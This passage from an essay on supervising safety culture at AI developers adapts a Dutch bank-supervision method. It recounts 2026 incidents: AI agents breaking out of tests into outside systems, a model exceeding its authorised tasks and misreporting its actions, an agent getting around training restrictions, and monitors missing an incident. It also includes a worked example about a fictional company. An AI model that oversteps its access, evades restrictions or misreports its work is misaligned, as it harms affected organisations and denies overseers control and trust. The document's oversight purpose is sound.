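DNB's approach might not work at an American company, even if the assessor had the right powers. Conley and colleagues heard repeatedly that Dutch business culture is "horizontal", meaning that people expect to work through problems together more or less as equals. Interviewees said this is not the norm in British and American business, or elsewhere in continental Europe. The researchers concluded that the method might not work abroad even if it succeeds in the Netherlands.

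Their doubt rests on what people in and around Dutch finance said about themselves, since the study had no foreign comparison. The doubt is still plausible, because DNB's challenging dialogue depends on directors being willing to reflect on their own behaviour. An American chief executive who expects a lawsuit may bring a lawyer to that conversation and be unwilling to do so. The evidence-gathering parts of the method depend less on goodwill. In any country, board papers, drafts and staff interviews can show who objected to a decision, if the assessor has a right to see the documents and interview the staff.

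Some Dutch bankers disliked having a 32-year-old, young enough to be their child, judge how they did their jobs. At an AI developer, the assessor's age would probably matter less than whether they understood the work. Researchers who had to explain basic terms to a psychologist might stop taking the questions seriously, which is another reason for a mixed team.

Banking may also have problems of its own. Conley and colleagues describe an experiment, published in *Nature* in 2014, in which 128 employees of an international bank tossed coins unobserved and reported the results, with $20 for each winning toss. Those first asked about their jobs reported 58.2% wins, against 51.6% for those asked about things like television. The researchers found no such effect in the other professions they tested, including information technology. If the result holds, a method designed around bankers' temptations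 may be aimed at the wrong ones in other industries. The result is weak evidence about whether AI developers are safer, however, because people can make reckless decisions without cheating, for instance if they sincerely believe that a competitor would do worse.

DNB may already have better evidence on whether its method works outside the Netherlands. Without naming any bank, it could report whether directors at the nine foreign banks in its 2023 review spoke as openly as those at the Dutch banks, and whether as many of their boards changed afterwards. The comparison would not settle the matter, because nine banks is a small sample and all of them were familiar with European supervision. But if the method worked only at the Dutch banks, anyone planning to use it in California would want to know that before starting interviews.

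## Assessing one release decision at an AI developer

Whoever gains the right to assess an AI developer will need a real decision to study. At a bank, DNB's specialists might reconstruct how the board approved an acquisition. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is a release decision, meaning whether to deploy, restrict, delay or withhold a model. OpenAI made an unusually public one in September 2026, when it shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. Outsiders can do the desk research on that decision, but they cannot interview the people who made it or watch them work, so the later stages of the assessment use an invented company.

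### Tone and accountability

An assessor could sort the public record under the FSB's four indicators: tone from the top, accountability, communication and challenge, and incentives. Anthropic, a close rival of OpenAI, disclosed its own incidents in the same months and is a useful comparison.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is stronger evidence of tone than a speech would be. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks and did not always describe accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent with hard tasks and keeping it from acting without permission. The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference, when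 a new model would have been most welcome.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after a summer of incidents and public criticism, so the decision does not show what its leaders would do in a quieter year. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute found was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations, though nobody has said which two. An assessor would want the documents for both decisions, to see whether OpenAI had set its standard before it knew the results.

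Leaders' statements are weaker evidence. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken out of a test and into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced a pause in training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In October he declined to appear before an Australian parliamentary inquiry into a related incident and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

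Anthropic can point to sacrifices it made before its incidents became public. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that in April the company froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, for about a month. The company also says it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. These are its own claims, but an assessor with access could easily check them against staffing records.

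The Australian incident has the clearest dates for assessing accountability. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days after that, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

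OpenAI has given two explanations for the 29 days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon told the inquiry the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff had thought of it as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical counterparts. Both may be true, but they would need different remedies. A rule on early notice would deal with the wish for certainty, but engineers who see only a technical problem need to work with someone who recognises the political one. An assessor would check whether anyone proposed telling the government in August and, if so, what reply they received.

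The delay alone does not prove concealment. The Australian agency's staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, rated the incident low impact, and concentrated on checking the technical facts. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written. The company says it has since notified more than 100 organisations of similar incidents, and it told the state of New South Wales about another one within 48 hours. That is an improvement, though OpenAI was by then under close public scrutiny.

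A failure inside OpenAI may matter more to an assessor than the slow email. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress writing to Anthropic's chief executive, noted OpenAI's admission that an internal team had seen its models communicating without authorisation in late May. Nobody escalated the significance of what the team had seen, and the agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Like the examiners at Wells Fargo, OpenAI had the evidence before it drew a conclusion from it.

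Anthropic also detected its own cases late. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during security tests. Casar pointed out that the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He also asked whether the company could confirm that there were only three. There was a fourth, from January, in records that the first search had missed. When Anthropic reported it, it also withdrew its earlier claim that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and said it should have avoided such strong statements.

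OpenAI waited for the facts and told Australia late, whereas Anthropic disclosed quickly and had to correct itself. Marking a company down for correcting itself would encourage late disclosure. It would be fairer for an assessor to ask when Anthropic first knew of the fourth case, because Anthropic says it found the missing records in August, yet its account of 31 August still mentions only three cases.

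Anthropic was also slow to detect a problem outside testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that safeguards against helping people build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. A supervisor would give Anthropic credit for disclosing this itself in August, then ask why nobody had noticed sooner.

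### Challenge and incentives

Staff at these companies object in public far more often than bank staff do. On 28 July, employees of several developers published a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter therefore shows that staff can sign a general statement their employer supports, but it is weak evidence that someone could oppose a particular launch the week before it happened.

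Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. They deny this, and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* they tell OpenAI's oversight committees that conduct that was normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal. Korbak also told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, and his evidence is second-hand, but an outside survey could measure whether staff are afraid without deciding who was right about the dismissals.

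Desk research cannot settle disputes over why someone was dismissed. In February, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a planned product release. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company's stated reason was discrimination against a colleague, an allegation the executive called "absolutely false". If several such cases all involved people who had objected to something, an assessor would have grounds to read the personnel files, but not yet to reach a conclusion.

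David Robinson, who resigned in October, would be particularly useful to interview because he says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's method of releasing models and then fixing problems "guarantees periodic failures". His argument is partly a criticism of strategy, which a culture assessment does not judge. The assessors would ask him whether people could make that argument before a launch, and what happened when they did.

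The company's history adds context, but hindsight can distort how it is read. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026), a personal website, reports that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned as chief executive within days. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Jan Leike, who led work on keeping advanced models under control, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety culture had lost out to "shiny products". People who leave in protest are not a fair sample of the staff, but similar complaints from people in different jobs, more than two years apart, are a good reason to examine the issue.

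The record contains less about incentives than about anything else. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four senior people in safety or ethics who had left, including the head of safety systems. This does not show that money was the reason they left. Outsiders do not know how the company pays the people who test its models, or whether those people lose money when a launch is delayed.

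### What an outside rating adds

The best-known outside rating of AI developers is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. In the summer 2026 edition, reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including governance and accountability. Anthropic came first with a score of 2.66, or C+, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

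Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. An assessor could ask each company who argued against the change.

As a rating of culture, however, the index rewards companies for writing things down, the same fault that Ashby and colleagues found in the FSB's draft. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that seven reviewers relied on public data and information from the companies. Four companies did not answer the survey, including all three with failing grades. They may be careless about safety or just uninterested in the survey. The index also has a campaigning purpose, since Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes its aim as making practices comparable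 to put reputational pressure on companies.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) came out on 7 July, and the two highest-ranked companies disclosed serious incidents within the month. OpenAI had just taken the lead in the index's risk assessment category, partly for its broad set of tests, and its agents broke out during one of those tests. Companies that test more have more test incidents, and companies that search their records find more of them, so a low-ranked developer that did neither would have had nothing to disclose. The disclosures therefore do not show that the ranking should be reversed.

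An assessor who had finished the desk research would therefore have a list of questions and no rating.

| Indicator | What the public record cannot show | Where an assessor would look |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Whether OpenAI's leaders would have shelved the model without a summer of bad publicity | Papers for the release of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier |
| Accountability | Who knew about the Medicare incident during the 29 days, and who chose to wait | Internal messages from 12 August to 10 September |
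| Communication and challenge | Whether staff object less since the dismissals | Written objections before and after; an anonymous survey |
| Incentives | What a delay costs the people who test the models | Terms of share awards and bonuses |

### Adapting the procedure

Northmere is a fictional AI developer, and all its figures are invented. It has 1,800 staff. Its founder is chief executive and holds 54% of the votes. It releases a model or a major update about 17 times a year. In the spring it released an agent on the announced date, although its safety staff had warned that the agent sometimes went beyond its instructions. Four assessors study that decision: two organisational psychologists, a former bank supervisor, and a former evaluator of AI models who explains technical matters but does not write the findings.

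Frequent releases help the assessors. A bank may make one large acquisition in five years, so its assessors have little choice of which decision to examine and nothing to compare it with. At Northmere, the team can pick one release at random from the past year, which prevents the company from offering its best example, and then skim the other 16 for written objections and what happened to them. However, Northmere will make two or three more releases during the assessment, so the assessors should report serious concerns immediately rather than wait for the final report.

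Much of the argument at such companies happens in writing before any meeting. Last summer Balesni posted a safety proposal in an OpenAI chat channel that included two dozen staff and the chief scientist, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. DNB had to rely largely on interviews to infer that some boards' informal decisions made the formal organisation pointless. At an AI developer, chat records often show who said what and when, so Northmere's assessors spend more time on them than on watching meetings.

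Chat records are also incomplete. Staff may move a delicate exchange to a private app with disappearing messages, as some of the dismissed researchers did, and they will do so more often once they know that assessors read the channels. If assessors asked staff to unlock their phones, as OpenAI's security officers asked its researchers to do, they would look like leak investigators and staff would stop confiding in them. Northmere's team asks the company to stop deleting records from the day the assessment is announced, reads only the channels connected with the release, and lets people volunteer private messages.

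Confidentiality agreements could prevent the interviews. At OpenAI, the rules on contact with outsiders became grounds for dismissal. Northmere must therefore tell all current and former staff in writing that they may share confidential information with the assessors. Anthropic's agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sets a precedent by allowing employees to share such information for METR's investigation of the test incidents. A separate agreement on day-to-day access excludes the design of the models, which a culture assessor rarely needs. The assessors should also control their own report. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from a pilot there.

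Nearly everyone at Northmere holds shares and so has a financial interest in launching on time. Suppose a member of the safety team holds shares worth $1.5 million and can sell them in a staff sale in four months. If a delayed release lowered the share price by 5%, that person would lose $75,000. Banks try to keep the pay of their control functions independent of the results of the business they check, and a developer could do the same by giving evaluators more cash and fewer shares. Shares can also make staff more careful, because a disaster would destroy their value, but this incentive may be weaker because a disaster is uncertain and the sale is already scheduled.

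Because Northmere's founder controls the company, the assessors send their report to the supervisor as well as the board. Northmere's non-executives can advise the founder but cannot dismiss him. OpenAI's board had that power and dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days. In the interviews, the assessors look for occasions when Northmere's founder changed his mind, since nobody else can overrule him.

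AI systems now do some of the work that the assessors judge. OpenAI uses its models to help review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic narrowed about 481 million records to 9.2 million and used its model Claude to review those. Anthropic's search found the same four incidents and nothing of similar severity, which is reassuring about incidents of a known kind. But Anthropic also reported that one set of its monitors would have missed the worst of the four, because the reasoning of the model under review led them to conclude that no real harm was involved.

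At Northmere, an AI system wrote the summary of test results for the release meeting. The assessors treat the summary as a document whose author they cannot interview, so they compare it with the raw results and ask who else has made that comparison. If they use an AI system to search the chat records, it should not be Northmere's own, and they should read a random sample of the messages it did not select.

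The interviews cover everyone who could have influenced the release.

| Role | Interviews | Main thing to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, including the founder | 4 | When each of them made up their mind |
| Non-executive directors | 3 | What reached them, and when |
| Safety evaluation staff | 7 | What they warned about, and what reply they got |
| Researchers who trained the model | 6 | Whether they shared the concern |
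| Product and sales staff | 5 | Who had promised the launch date |
| Security, legal and policy staff | 4 | Whether anybody asked them |
| People who left in the past year | 5 | What they would not have said as employees |
| Total | 34 | |

The team also surveys 600 people in research, safety and product, and 390 reply. Two assessors observe three weekly release reviews, two safety committee meetings and one board meeting.

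| Work | Assessor days |
|---|---|
| Desk research and choice of decision | 20 |
| Reconstruction from chat, documents and test results | 30 |
| Interviews (34, with two assessors, half a day each) | 34 |
| Survey | 12 |
| Observation (six meetings, with two assessors, one day each) | 12 |
| Sorting, peer challenge and rating | 24 |
| Report and feedback | 12 |
| Total | 144 |

That is 36 days for each of the four, or a little over seven weeks. Five such assessments a year would take 720 days, which a team of five could manage.

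### How the instruments agree and conflict

Before the first interview, the assessors write down what would count as evidence of real challenge: at least one release in the past year that the company delayed against the founder's initial wishes.

They then reconstruct the spring release. On day one, a member of the safety team wrote in the release channel that the new agent had exceeded its instructions in 9 of 200 test runs, compared with 2 of 200 for its predecessor. On day two, the head of safety asked for a two-week delay. The founder replied within the hour that customers already had the date and that the team should find a way to meet it. Three people had objected by then, and nobody addressed the substance of their objections after his message. The summary for the meeting on day nine included the new agent's 9 runs but left out the predecessor's 2. The meeting lasted 25 minutes and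 approved the release with a limit on what the agent could do without being asked.

The team's draft finding is that objections stop counting once the launch date is public. The instruments seem to disagree about it.

| Instrument | Result | Supports the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat records | Three objections before the founder's message, no answers on the substance after it | Yes |
| Interviews | 9 of 13 safety staff and researchers would not bother to object after a date is public; all four executives say anyone can stop a launch | Split by rank |
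| Survey | 81% can raise a safety concern without harm to their careers | Apparently not |
| Observed meetings | Five objections in three release reviews, all of them answered | Apparently not |

The finding can stand even though the survey and interview results seem to conflict, because they covered different things. The survey question was about whether it was safe to object, while the interviews were about whether objecting was any use. Staff at a friendly company with fixed release dates can feel safe objecting and still think it pointless. On a second survey question, only 34% thought a concern raised in the last week before a release could change it. The meetings are also consistent with the finding if the real argument had taken place in the chat channel several days before.

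This explanation fits everything found so far, which should make the assessors suspicious of it. They test it on the past year's 17 releases, which drew 21 written objections. Of the 12 made before the company had announced a date, 7 led to a change, compared with 1 of the 9 made afterwards. If timing made no difference, early objections would do at least this much better by chance about 4% of the time. Late objections might be weaker, so the technical adviser grades all 21 without seeing their dates or outcomes. The adviser rates 7 of the 12 early objections as serious and 6 of the 9 late ones.

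The numbers are so small that if two more of the late objections had led to changes, chance would produce such a gap about a quarter of the time, and the team would have to rely on the interviews. In a real company the dates would also be less clear, since somebody has often chosen a launch date before anyone announces it.

The only late objection that worked came in March, when the security team persuaded the founder to postpone an announced release by nine days. The assessors had agreed to look for evidence against their first impression. This is such evidence, and they must count it in the rating.

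The team then applies DNB's two tests to choose the colour. Northmere has suffered no serious harm, which points to orange. The second test is insight. The founder at first replies that late objections are usually minor, but when the assessors show him the adviser's blind grades, he accepts that he had stopped the discussion without meaning to. The peer challengers read his written reply and agree that he recognises the problem, and the team rates Northmere orange. If he had kept insisting that anyone could stop a launch and that the figures were a coincidence, the team would have had grounds for red even without serious harm.

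Northmere chooses its own remedy. It will announce release dates only after the safety team has finished testing, and the head of safety may postpone any release by ten days without the founder's agreement. People will also check its AI system's summaries against the raw results. The assessors return after six more releases, or about four months, and count the late objections again. They should worry if there are none, because staff may have given up writing them.

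### Outcomes that arrive sooner than failures

There are perhaps ten AI developers, so there will be too few failures to learn whether a red rating predicts one. To test its ratings, a supervisor needs events that happen many times a year at every company and that should go better where the culture is good.

One possible measure is the time from a warning to a decision. It would run from the first written warning, whether from a person or an automated monitor, until someone with the power to halt the work decides what to do. Recent cases vary widely. In September a monitor alerted OpenAI 15 minutes after an agent in training had got around its restrictions, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In the Medicare case, the people affected were told 29 days after the incident was recorded. The observation in late May apparently led to no decision before the attack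 in July.

The measured delay depends heavily on the starting point. Counted from the event, the Medicare delay was 83 days. A supervisor should record the time to detection separately, because otherwise a company that searches its records would look slower than one that never looks. The official end point can also mislead. Northmere's meeting took place eight days after the warning, but the founder had in effect decided on day two.

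A second candidate measure is the share of overruled objections that later prove right. OpenAI staff warned leaders and the board about weak security for years, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. One researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a memo in 2023 about the risk that China could obtain the company's research, and shared it with board members after an outsider had broken into OpenAI's internal chat. In July 2026, outside security researchers got into some of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

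That looks like a strong case of warnings that came true, but journalists searched for it after the event and relied on five anonymous people. Nobody has counted the warnings that did not come true, and a useful measure needs both. Northmere overruled 13 of its 21 objections last year. If 3 of the 13 proved right within six months, that 23% share may be reasonable, because a company that accepted every objection would release very little. But if all three came from the security team, which made only four of the 13, the assessors would have found a team whose warnings the company disregards.

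Objections can also come from automated monitors. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' correct warnings about flawed training environments, so the models kept learning from those environments. An assessor could take 100 dismissed warnings at random, ask an independent expert to judge each one again, and count the wrong dismissals. This would take a few weeks and could be done without waiting for an accident.

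Companies would learn to improve all of these figures without improving their culture.

| Measure | How a company could game it | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Time from warning to decision | Discourage written warnings, label them "questions", or quickly decide to "continue and monitor" | Find warnings by searching the chat records; check what changed after the decision |
| Overruled objections later borne out | Accept trivial objections, record serious ones as "resolved", or define "borne out" narrowly | Let outsiders draw the sample and judge outcomes without knowing the company's view |
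| Wrongly dismissed monitor alerts | Make the monitor less sensitive so that it raises fewer alerts | Plant known flaws and count how many the monitor catches |
| Time from discovery to telling those affected | Send a vague message to a general inbox, or postpone "discovery" until an inquiry ends | Count from the first internal record until a responsible person replies |

Staff can game the measures as well. If having objected protects people's careers when a release goes wrong, cautious staff will object to every release, and the share of objections that prove right will fall for reasons unrelated to leadership.

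Even with honest figures, validating the assessors' ratings would take time. Suppose ten developers each overrule 13 objections a year, and assessors rate five of the companies green and five orange or red. If 10% of overruled objections later prove right at the green companies and 25% at the others, one year of data gives a little over a 60% chance of detecting the difference, and two years about 90%. The real chances are lower, because objections at the same company resemble each other. But a supervisor could realistically wait two or three years, whereas DNB would need about 25 years to learn as much from failures.

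The comparison would leave out the company where staff are most afraid to object, because it would have no written objections to assess. Assessors should therefore report the number of objections next to the share that proved right, and visit the developer with the fewest objections first.
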